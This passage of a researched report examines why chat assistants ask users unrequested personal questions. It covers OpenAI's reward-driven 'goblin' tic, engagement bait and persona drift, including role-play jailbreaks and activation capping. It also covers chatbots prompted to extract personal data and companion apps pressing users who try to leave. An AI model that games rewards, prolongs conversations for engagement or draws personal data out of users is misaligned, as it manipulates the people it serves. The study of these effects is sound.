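Comparing outputs for the same task rules out one explanation for the higher scores, that some tasks both invite goblins and score well. The outputs with goblins may still have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour. This makes little difference to the habit, because if goblins and playfulness occur together, rewarding one makes both more frequent.

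#### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company therefore tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A model uses the same parameters whichever system prompt it receives, so a change made under one prompt can easily affect its replies under another.

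Reusing the model's own outputs in training probably made the tic more common. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and the model then produces the tic more often. Developers use some of those outputs as example conversations for further training, which makes the tic more common still. A search of the example conversations for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

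In the second formula, each round of training multiplies the odds from the previous round, so a loop like this has a large effect. In the worked example, a second identical round would start from 45% instead of 10% and raise the share of replies with a personal question to about 86%.

The habit spread unevenly across the personalities that people used. According to OpenAI figures reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881.4% under Nerdy, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, but hardly changed or fell slightly under Professional and Efficient. It seems that a system prompt asking for a businesslike manner could hide the habit even though the model had learned it.

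Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the publication that the likely source was the stage of training in which people give feedback on replies. OpenAI pointed to a more specific source, a reward for one personality, and didn't say that users' ratings were responsible. Riedl also said that a company may mean a broad set of qualities by "nerdy" while the model finds a narrow way to score highly, which fits this case well.

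#### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. This is the strongest evidence in the account that the habit had become part of the model itself, because the retired Nerdy prompt couldn't have been producing it.

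Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals and creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command for people who wanted to run Codex without the ban.

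The instruction hides the habit, while the changes to the reward and the data are meant to prevent it. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes, so their success is unproven. The whole account also comes from OpenAI, but there is little reason to doubt the main story, because the account is specific, it includes the embarrassing parts, and the separate pieces of evidence agree.

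#### From goblins to questions

OpenAI's investigation shows that rewarding one style of speaking can produce a habit nobody asked for, and that the habit can spread to conversations with users who never chose that style. Rewarding warmth could produce personal questions in the same way. OpenAI did not report looking for such questions, and there is no evidence yet that they spread as mentions of goblins did.

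A question usually comes at the end of a reply, and the user's answer shapes what comes next, whereas a user can ignore the word "goblin". This might make a questioning habit easier for raters to notice and reject. But the habit is harder to count than uses of "goblin", because a search for question marks would also find every useful request for clarification.

Users originally complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI's search for verbal tics turned up mentions of goblins. Those mentions hardly explain the complaint, and OpenAI doesn't say what else it found. Personal questions could be one reason for it, but the published account doesn't confirm that users were getting them.

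### Curiosity as a trained trait

Developers also train personality on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude 3 was the company's first model with "character training", meant to give it traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic wanted Claude to show curiosity about the views and values of the people it talks with. An assistant with that trait might well ask a user whether work gives life meaning.

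The training uses no human raters. Claude writes messages a user might send that relate to a trait, such as questions about values. It then writes several replies to each message with the list of traits in view, and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. A reward model learns from the rankings and guides further training. The formulas above apply here too, with Claude's rankings replacing the raters' votes, so if replies that ask the user something seem more curious, they will rank higher and become more frequent.

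*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a version of the process for openly available models. In the system prompt, the researchers tell a teacher model that it has a deep desire to express certain traits, and the teacher's reasoning starts with a sentence about making the response fit them. They then train another model on the replies, without the prompt or the reasoning. That model learns to show the traits even when nothing in the conversation calls for them. The researchers intend this transfer, whereas the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond their original prompt by accident.

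*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, notes that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Training Claude to be curious in conversations about ethics could therefore also make it curious about users who only want help posting a parcel.

Training Claude to be curious is a plausible cause of its personal questions to users, but the evidence is indirect. None of the example traits Anthropic quotes includes an instruction to ask questions, and a listener can be curious without asking many. Anthropic says its researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour, but its post gives no counts of questions. Researchers could test the effect directly by training two copies of a model, one with the curiosity trait and one without, and counting the unrequested questions each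 asks after practical requests.

The explanation is weaker for the postal conversation, because that assistant was ChatGPT and OpenAI has not described a comparable trait for its September 2024 models. The later Nerdy prompt included an instruction to be enthusiastic about philosophy. If mentions of goblins could spread from that prompt, a tendency toward philosophical conversation could have too, but OpenAI reports no measurements of that.

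### Imitation of polite conversation

An assistant may ask people about themselves because people ask each other such questions. In its post on the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to be conversational and warm, but that this training is far from a full explanation of Claude's human-like behaviour. Such behaviour "appears to be the default", and the company says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

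The postal conversation fits this explanation because it followed the pattern of ordinary small talk. However, the models the forum member tested did not return the question "How are you?", which is about the most common courtesy in English. If the models were only imitating people, that courtesy should have appeared more readily than a question about what someone finds rewarding in their career, so post-training had apparently made it rare.

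In the second formula, training multiplies the old probability of a reply, so it can't favour a reply that the model would never have produced. This suggests that the model first learns to ask personal questions by imitating human conversation, and rewards then make these questions more or less common. Imitation doesn't explain why the assistant carried on after the user said they needed to get back to work, because a polite person would have stopped. Rewards could explain it, since a rater who judges a single reply may never see what happens when somebody declines.

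### Stored notes about the user

ChatGPT's Memory feature can make a personal question much more likely in one person's chats alone. Unlike the other causes, it doesn't change the model itself.

It is also the only one of these causes that a developer has publicly linked to particular personal questions, as OpenAI did after the question about the first week at high school. Even in that case, the model could have used the same notes to offer help with homework instead of asking a question.

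A stored note may have prompted the assistant's questions to the postal user, but this has not been confirmed. Someone could test it by removing the notes and seeing whether the questions stop. If the questions came from training, they should continue.

### Commercial rewards for longer use

Many users suspect that chatbots are simply trying to keep them talking. In 2025 and 2026 people complained about "chatbait", closing offers that seem to have this purpose. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes an offer to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes ChatGPT giving a clear and complete answer about heart valve replacement, then offering to list famous people who had had valve surgery.

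MediaCat argues that OpenAI has a financial reason to want longer conversations. ChatGPT has a very large number of users, but most don't use it much: 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. OpenAI was not yet profitable, and people who stay longer are worth more to advertisers. This incentive isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI made conversation length part of a training reward.

Users' reports suggest that the offers had causes beyond one model's prompt. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question*, a user says that GPT-4o would stop adding them when told to, whereas GPT-5 kept adding them. That agrees with the large increase that Findeis and colleagues measured for GPT-5-Chat. But a habit can persist despite instructions whether or not the developer intended it. The post *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT* describes the closing questions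 as artificial, but suggests that they may be partly meant to help less experienced people who don't know what to ask next.

The measurements also fit poorly with a steady commercial push for longer conversations. OpenAI had the same reasons to want them when it released GPT-5.1-Chat, but that model's rate of closing questions fell back to about GPT-4o's. Its replies were also far shorter than GPT-4o's, so the drop in questions may have been part of a general shortening of replies.

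A developer that trains a model on what users do next could unintentionally reward longer use. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' next messages. Under its labelling instructions, a message that merely continues the conversation, such as "Okay, next question", counts as neutral, and a high label requires clear enthusiasm or satisfaction. A cruder system that rewarded every further message would favour any question that got an answer. Even under *WildReward*'s instructions, the postal conversation might have scored well for a while, since the user answered three personal questions and thanked the assistant for its interest.

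Anthropic rejects engagement as a goal. *Claude's Character* calls an excessive desire to be engaging undesirable, and the constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Claude Opus 4.7 still ended its replies with questions noticeably more often than GPT-4o, so a high rate of closing questions is poor evidence of a commercial motive. The commercial explanation is strongest for offers like the one about famous patients, which give the user an easy reason to send another message. It is weaker for a question about what someone finds rewarding in their work, which takes more effort to answer. In the postal case, the user turned the assistant off after it asked that kind of question.

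## How a conversation can move an assistant away from its default persona

A model can behave quite differently at the start and end of one chat, even though its training finished before the chat began. Bing's chatbot began its conversation with Kevin Roose as a formal search assistant and later declared its love for him. A model's default persona is the character it shows when nobody has asked it to play another. Persona drift happens when a model moves away from that character during a conversation without being told to.

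Drift could plausibly lead to unrequested questions, since a model that has started to behave like a friend may ask what a friend would ask. Researchers have measured drift in chats, debates between models and long coding sessions. None report how often the models asked users personal questions, so the evidence for this idea is only indirect.

### Finding the default persona inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Activations change with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Each list marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. If the activations for assistant-like replies lie in a different region from those for a pirate's replies, researchers can measure where any new reply falls between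 the two.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such a measure for three downloadable models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A second language model rated how fully each reply played its role, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't play it. They averaged the activations from the remaining replies to get a role vector, a single point that represents the role. They also recorded 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself.

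The biggest difference among the roles was much the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default persona lay almost at the consultants' extreme. The Assistant Axis follows nearly the same line. It is the difference between two averages:

v = mean activations of the default persona − mean of the role vectors

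Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number, which is higher when the activations are closer to those of the default persona than to those of the other characters.

The researchers then checked that the axis affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it. They told Qwen in a system prompt to be a debugger, then asked its name. Normally it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

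This measure leaves out much of what happens in a model. In ordinary chat replies, differences between personas together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

### Which conversations caused drift

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track a model through conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role, in case one behaved unusually. The model under test had no system prompt.

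Coding and writing conversations kept all three models close to their default persona throughout. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three well away from it, whichever model played the user. The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning and checked which groups came before the highest and lowest projections.

| Messages that kept the model near its default persona | Messages that moved it away |
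|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

Most of Roose's questions to Bing about its rules and feelings would belong in the right-hand column, while a question about the postal service clearly belongs in the left.

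#### Whether drift builds up

A user's message predicts where the assistant's next reply will fall on the axis much better than it predicts how far that reply will move from the previous one. Lu and colleagues found this by converting about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then using these to predict both. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change. The projection falls turn by turn in therapy and philosophy conversations, but this may reflect what users say in each message more than a gradual drift from one reply to the next.

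"The Assistant Axis" concludes that a model's distance from its default persona depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, each message about grief moves the model, and it ends up further away later in the conversation because the simulated users disclose more as they go on. Length alone would have little effect, so a model that answered practical questions for an hour would stay close to its default persona.

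The two figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Messages within one conversation resemble each other, so a program could use a single message to tell therapy from coding and predict the position fairly well from that alone. It would predict the change badly, because the kind of conversation stays the same from one reply to the next. The user's message also depends on what the model has just written, so earlier replies can still matter by influencing the user. A cleaner test would send the model an identical message after two turns and after fourteen, and compare the replies.

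One of the paper's case studies comes closer to such a test. The conversation opened with an instruction to play an unethical character, and Qwen's projection dropped. Questions about the character's background kept it low, but requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought it back into the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request about half the time, though it had consistently complied with earlier ones. A user can therefore reverse drift unintentionally by asking for something practical. Roose's question about rakes had a similar effect on Bing, at least briefly.

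### Activation capping

Drift matters to developers mainly because it can make a model easier to lead into harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations with Qwen in different roles and followed each opening separately with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. Across the models, the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. The role also made a difference. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

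Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection while the model is writing. At each chosen layer the program replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ (tau) is the floor. Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v raises the projection by 3, to 5. If the projection were 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 would be 0, and h would not change. In two dimensions, with the axis along the first, the formula turns the point (2, 9) into (5, 9). It leaves the other dimensions unchanged, along with whatever they represent, such as the subject of the reply.

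The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, which is roughly the average for default replies. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a role to play. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer, and a few rose slightly. Without the cap, the attacks had worked between 65% and 89% of the time on the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about one in four succeeding even at the lowest of those rates. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the cap look slightly better than it is.

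The evidence that capping helps with natural drift, as opposed to deliberate attacks, comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen's uncapped reply told the user they were "touching the edges of something real", while its capped reply discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed an isolated user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model responded to the messages as signs of serious distress. These examples can't show how often capping helps, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

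None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used the extended reasoning that many newer assistants use. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which a developer has for its own models but an operator using a model through an API usually doesn't.

Capping only takes effect when the projection falls below the floor, so it won't change an assistant's habit of asking personal questions if the assistant does so while well within its default persona.

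### Two models with nobody to interrupt them

The best-known example of a conversation turning philosophical by itself comes from tests in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a human user. Anthropic described the tests in the model's system card, a report on its tests and behaviour published with its release in May 2025. Anthropic connected the two copies and gave them prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most were exchanging spiritual or poetic messages, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or deliberate silence. In a sample of 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral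 emojis.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points.

The openings of these conversations are more relevant to unrequested questions than the bliss is. In one published transcript, the first copy says hello, then asks the other what being an AI is like for it and whether it ever wonders about its own consciousness. Nobody had told the first copy to raise the subject. But it also had no task to keep to, and it knew it was addressing another AI, which made the question about as natural as asking a colleague about the job.

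When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The most extreme behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on the models being unable to stop. But even when another program gave Claude specific tasks or roles in automated safety tests, Claude reached the bliss state within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

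*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions a possible explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander. When two copies of a model talk to each other, each returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, and the small increases compound. To take an invented figure, if every reply were 10% warmer than the message it answered, warmth would grow about 17-fold in 30 replies (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). This accounts for the escalation and for its absence in most ordinary chats, where a person with a practical question doesn't amplify the assistant's tone, but it doesn't explain why the subject is so often consciousness.

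*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations with itself ended in bliss, but that this ending disappeared from the 4.5 models onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations mostly dwindled to exchanges of single emojis. Mythos Preview still typically opened by raising uncertainty about its own experience and asking its partner for genuine reflection, and 55% of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of being unable to end. Where these conversations end up evidently depends on how a developer trains each model.

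#### How one model changes another

Ko and Geiping wanted to know whether such end states occur only in Claude. They had seven models from several developers debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They turned each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, so that differences between topics would not obscure differences between models.

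Models that debated themselves started in a shared region and separated, each moving towards its own area. The paper measures this by dividing the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. This is weak evidence because the formula can't give a result below 1. The average squared distance between two clusters equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so even two identical clusters would score 2. Their reruns provide better evidence. Selected debates ended in comparable places when repeated with three random seeds, and the models still separated when nobody assigned them sides.

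When two different models debated each other, the gap between their final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than the gap between the final replies each gave when debating itself. Some models shifted more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it usually does and 1 means it ended where its partner usually does, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude Haiku talked about the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began doing so too. GPT-4o mini was among the models that made their partners more flattering.

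This supports Microsoft's suggestion that Bing sometimes copied the user's tone, because it shows that a model's manner can shift towards that of its conversation partner. A user who chats personally may therefore get personal chat back. However, the experiment did not include people, and the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner's usual position.

### Manner after a long coding session

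Lu and colleagues found that coding kept a model near its default persona, but their conversations stopped at 15 turns. People now use coding agents, assistants that edit files and run programs, in sessions that last for hours. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user messages.

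To test a model partway through a coding session, the researchers copied the session up to that point and, in the copy, asked the model to set the coding aside for one brief, unrelated question. They then discarded the copy, so the test couldn't affect the original session. They also asked the same model the same question after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, one model said it had no preference after the filler, which scored 3, but chose Python after the coding session, which scored 0.

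Researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user messages, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15, for a model that became slightly more assistant-like, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a later round with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

The timing is again evidence against slow accumulation. Some models shifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the agent replaces earlier text with a summary to save space, also made no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions. Capping the number of turns, as Microsoft did with Bing, would do little to prevent a shift that starts this early.

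Ding and colleagues' result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding about coding. Lu and colleagues looked at replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself, which is the sort of message that moves a model away from its default. The filler condition included the same question, though, so the session must have contributed something. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the history of that particular session need not have been the cause. The two studies may also be measuring different things, since Ding and colleagues did not reproduce the behaviour they had scored when they steered activations along one axis.

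The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions was 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3. Across five judges from different model families, the average was positive for some and negative for others. Their rankings of models by drift were more consistent. In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the change may be imitation of Claude.

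It is also debatable whether choosing Python is a failure. The scoring counts disclaiming preferences as the correct behaviour, but a developer might be happy for its assistant to name a favourite language when a user asks. An unrequested question is different because the assistant raises the subject itself.

### Reminding a model of its role

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the assistant's manner by placing a short exchange just before the test question. The exchange contained a reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and an example reply consisting only of a one-line command. It is about 78 tokens long and can be added without access to the system prompt. Adding it raised nearly every model's score to near the maximum.

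The recovery is weak evidence about what caused the drift. A model that has just been told it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally disclaim one when asked for its favourite language. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. In a separate test of whether models kept to a required output format, a control message of the same form that didn't mention the persona worked equally well. On the original questions, simply repeating the instructions raised scores to the same ceiling. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as a general reset, which may be enough for a developer who only wants the old manner back.

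*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders and ways of timing them. The assigned persona was a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models played the student in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had largely stopped showing the symptoms by the end. An explanation from earlier research is that the system prompt influences each reply less as the text after it grows.

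The table gives the reduction in the rate of decline once the interventions could take effect, compared with conversations that had none.

| What the researchers added | When they added it | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| The full description of the persona | At fixed points | 35% |
| The full description of the persona | When drift passed a threshold | 38% |
| A two-sentence reminder | At fixed points | 22% |
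| A two-sentence reminder | When drift passed a threshold | 27% |
| An instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | When drift passed a threshold | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening gave no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more interventions. Leins and colleagues point out that a threshold can only trigger an intervention after the drift has happened. The content of the message mattered much more. In the last method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its starting level and wrote a new instruction each time. But it used the same questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure success, so its instructions may have been tailored to that measure. The method also combined several changes, and we can't tell from the study which of them helped.

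This differs from the drift Lu and colleagues studied, in which assistants lost the character that training had given them. The student was losing one that a prompt had imposed. Leins and colleagues left default personas out because earlier work had found that they hardly drift. That finding doesn't contradict the results from therapy-like and philosophical talk, because a default persona presumably shows few ADHD symptoms to begin with and so has little room to fall on this scale.

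The findings apply most directly to operators who use the system prompt to tell the assistant to be brisk and keep to the task. If the assistant follows that instruction less closely as a chat gets longer, repeating it in full at regular intervals is a sensible first remedy. A message pointing out the specific lapse, such as the assistant's question about the user's job, may work better, but nobody has tested that.

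### Drift as a cause of unrequested questions

These studies measured a model's internal position, its manner, or how often it gave harmful replies. An assistant could score well on all three measures and still ask every user about their career. In most of the conversations, a user had already brought up feelings or the nature of AI, or two models were talking to each other. The harder case is an assistant that changes the subject when a user wants practical help.

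Anthropic's system card gives one rough indication of how often blissful philosophical talk occurred with real users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 for signs of extreme happiness in the model and found 1,787. About 4% of those fell into a group that explored consciousness, which is roughly 70 conversations, or one in 3,600 of all those screened. The screen would have missed calmer philosophical talk, and the published figures don't show whether Claude or the user brought up consciousness.

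It isn't clear which end of the Assistant Axis is associated with more questions. Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had not had post-training towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". This made the models describe supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often. People in those jobs routinely ask personal questions, so a question about what someone finds rewarding in their work could come from a model well within its default persona. But the same push made one of the models, an earlier Llama, less likely to describe itself with traits like curious and open-minded, which suggests that questions might become more common as a model moves away from that persona.

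Little in the postal conversation could have caused drift before the assistant asked about the user's job. The conversation was short, the request was practical, and the user had said nothing personal. Drift more plausibly explains what followed. Once the user began describing their work and why they had chosen it, each message was more personal than a question about the post, and the latest message appears to strongly influence a model's position. A habit from training could have produced the opening question, and the user's polite answers could then have kept the assistant conversational.

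Researchers could check this with conversations like the ones Lu and colleagues simulated, by counting the unrequested questions in each reply and comparing the counts with the projections. The coding and writing conversations would be the most informative because the user had a task throughout. If the questions were more common in replies with low projections, drift would be a likely cause. If they were just as common in replies with high projections, the habit would be part of the default persona, and developers would have to change it in training.

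## What is known about the effects of such questions on users

The user in the postal conversation answered three personal questions, felt slightly uncomfortable and turned the assistant off. Another user might have told it much more, grown fond of it or learned something about their career. Researchers have studied what people reveal to chatbots, how attached they become, how long they stay, and whether questions bother them or help them think.

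Most of this evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of chatbots built to collect personal data, companion apps that people open for company, and written replies that people rated without having a conversation. How well the findings apply to someone asking a practical question, such as one about postage, depends a good deal on whether the people studied had chosen a personal conversation.

### What people reveal

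Computers could get people to reveal personal information long before language models existed. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) identified two factors that affect whether people reveal intimate information to a computer, which are reciprocity (the computer shares something before it asks) and the order of the questions. A second experiment gave evidence that such exchanges can affect how consumers behave afterwards. The postal assistant's questions also followed a natural order, starting with the user's job and then turning to what they found rewarding about it.

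The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial with 502 adults, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined four system prompts with three openly available models to make 12 chatbots. Each participant talked to one chatbot about anything they liked, then answered questions about privacy and trust. Until the end, participants knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. The models refused when told directly to collect personal details, so the researchers told them to play an investigator building a profile.

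A program counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. Participants also reported whether they had given false information. To check these reports, the researchers took a sample of 70 people who said they had, and compared what they had told the chatbot with their records on Prolific, the recruitment website. The researchers could check the answers of 41 people, and 40 of them had given false information. The last column of the table shows which chatbots those 40 had talked to.

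| What the prompt told the chatbot to do | Personal information disclosed | Conversations in which participants expressed discomfort | Confirmed cases of false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat normally | Least, usually close to none | Not reported | 3 |
| Ask openly for personal information in every reply | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| Meet the user's request, then ask | About as much as with open asking | 19% | 17 |
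| Meet the request, respond with empathy and reassurance, then ask | Less than with open asking, but far more than in normal chat | None | 4 |

The third chatbot, like the postal assistant, answers and then asks a personal question. The fourth is closer in manner, because the postal assistant also said something positive about each reply. Zhan and colleagues call the fourth chatbot's friendly approach the most effective. Participants rarely reported giving it false answers, trusted it as much as the normal chatbot, and found its questions about as relevant and justified, although it did not collect the most information.

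Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. Many also gave their job titles, but fewer gave details of their health or income. The researchers also tried a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for the same kinds of information. Only 24% disclosed anything on the form, compared with over 90% of those who talked to the data-collecting chatbots. People seem to find it much harder to skip a question in conversation than on a form.

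How much people disclosed also depended on how often the chatbot asked. They disclosed the least to chatbots built on a Mistral model, which usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges but went back to only answering once participants asked questions of their own. They disclosed the most to the largest Llama model, which often asked several questions at once. A smaller Llama model responded to someone's remarks about beaches by asking "what do you do for a living?"

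The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to ordinary assistants. The chatbots were instructed to ask repeatedly, and the researchers paid experienced survey-takers to talk to them. The postal assistant may have had no such instruction, and its user had other things to do. But people do answer personal questions from a chatbot, and a friendly manner makes them less wary. This matters whatever the developer intended, because the answers are still in the conversation.

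Some evidence comes from conversations that people had with AI for their own reasons. *Generative Confidants* (2026) studied people who sought emotional support from AI, using diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. In 42 of 75 conversations, the AI asked a personal question within its first three messages. One participant wrote that she had been feeling low, the AI asked what had been going on, and she described how lethargic her life had become. Among three participants who wanted the AI to respond like a psychotherapist, 82 of the 95 replies contained personal questions. These people had raised their feelings themselves, so the questions fitted the conversation. The study had no comparison group, so the transcripts can't show how much the participants would have said without being asked.

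### Attachment and longer use

In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The trial should have had a good chance of showing an effect if personal conversation were enough to make people lonelier or more dependent. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, including personal as opposed to non-personal conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

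A result that isn't significant does not prove that there was no effect. If the three conversation groups were equal in size, each had about 327 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups would detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations about four times in five. The trial could easily have missed a smaller difference. It also varied the type of conversation rather than whether the chatbot asked about someone's life unprompted. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the link between heavy use and harm doesn't show that the use caused the harm.

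How a chatbot talks may affect users more than what it talks about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) altered models' activations, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis, to make them seek or avoid a relationship with the user. After participants talked to relationship-seeking versions, their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 percentage points higher (confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). The effect was largest at moderate settings, not the strongest. On average, the versions did not differ significantly in how often conversations included a goodbye, which the researchers treated as a sign of attachment. Intentions stated in a survey are also weaker evidence than later behaviour. Still, the peak at moderate settings suggests that an assistant can have some influence on users without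 being as effusive as Bing's chatbot.

#### When the user tries to leave

The postal assistant asked another question after the user had said they needed to get back to work. The best evidence about questions at that moment comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of these apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

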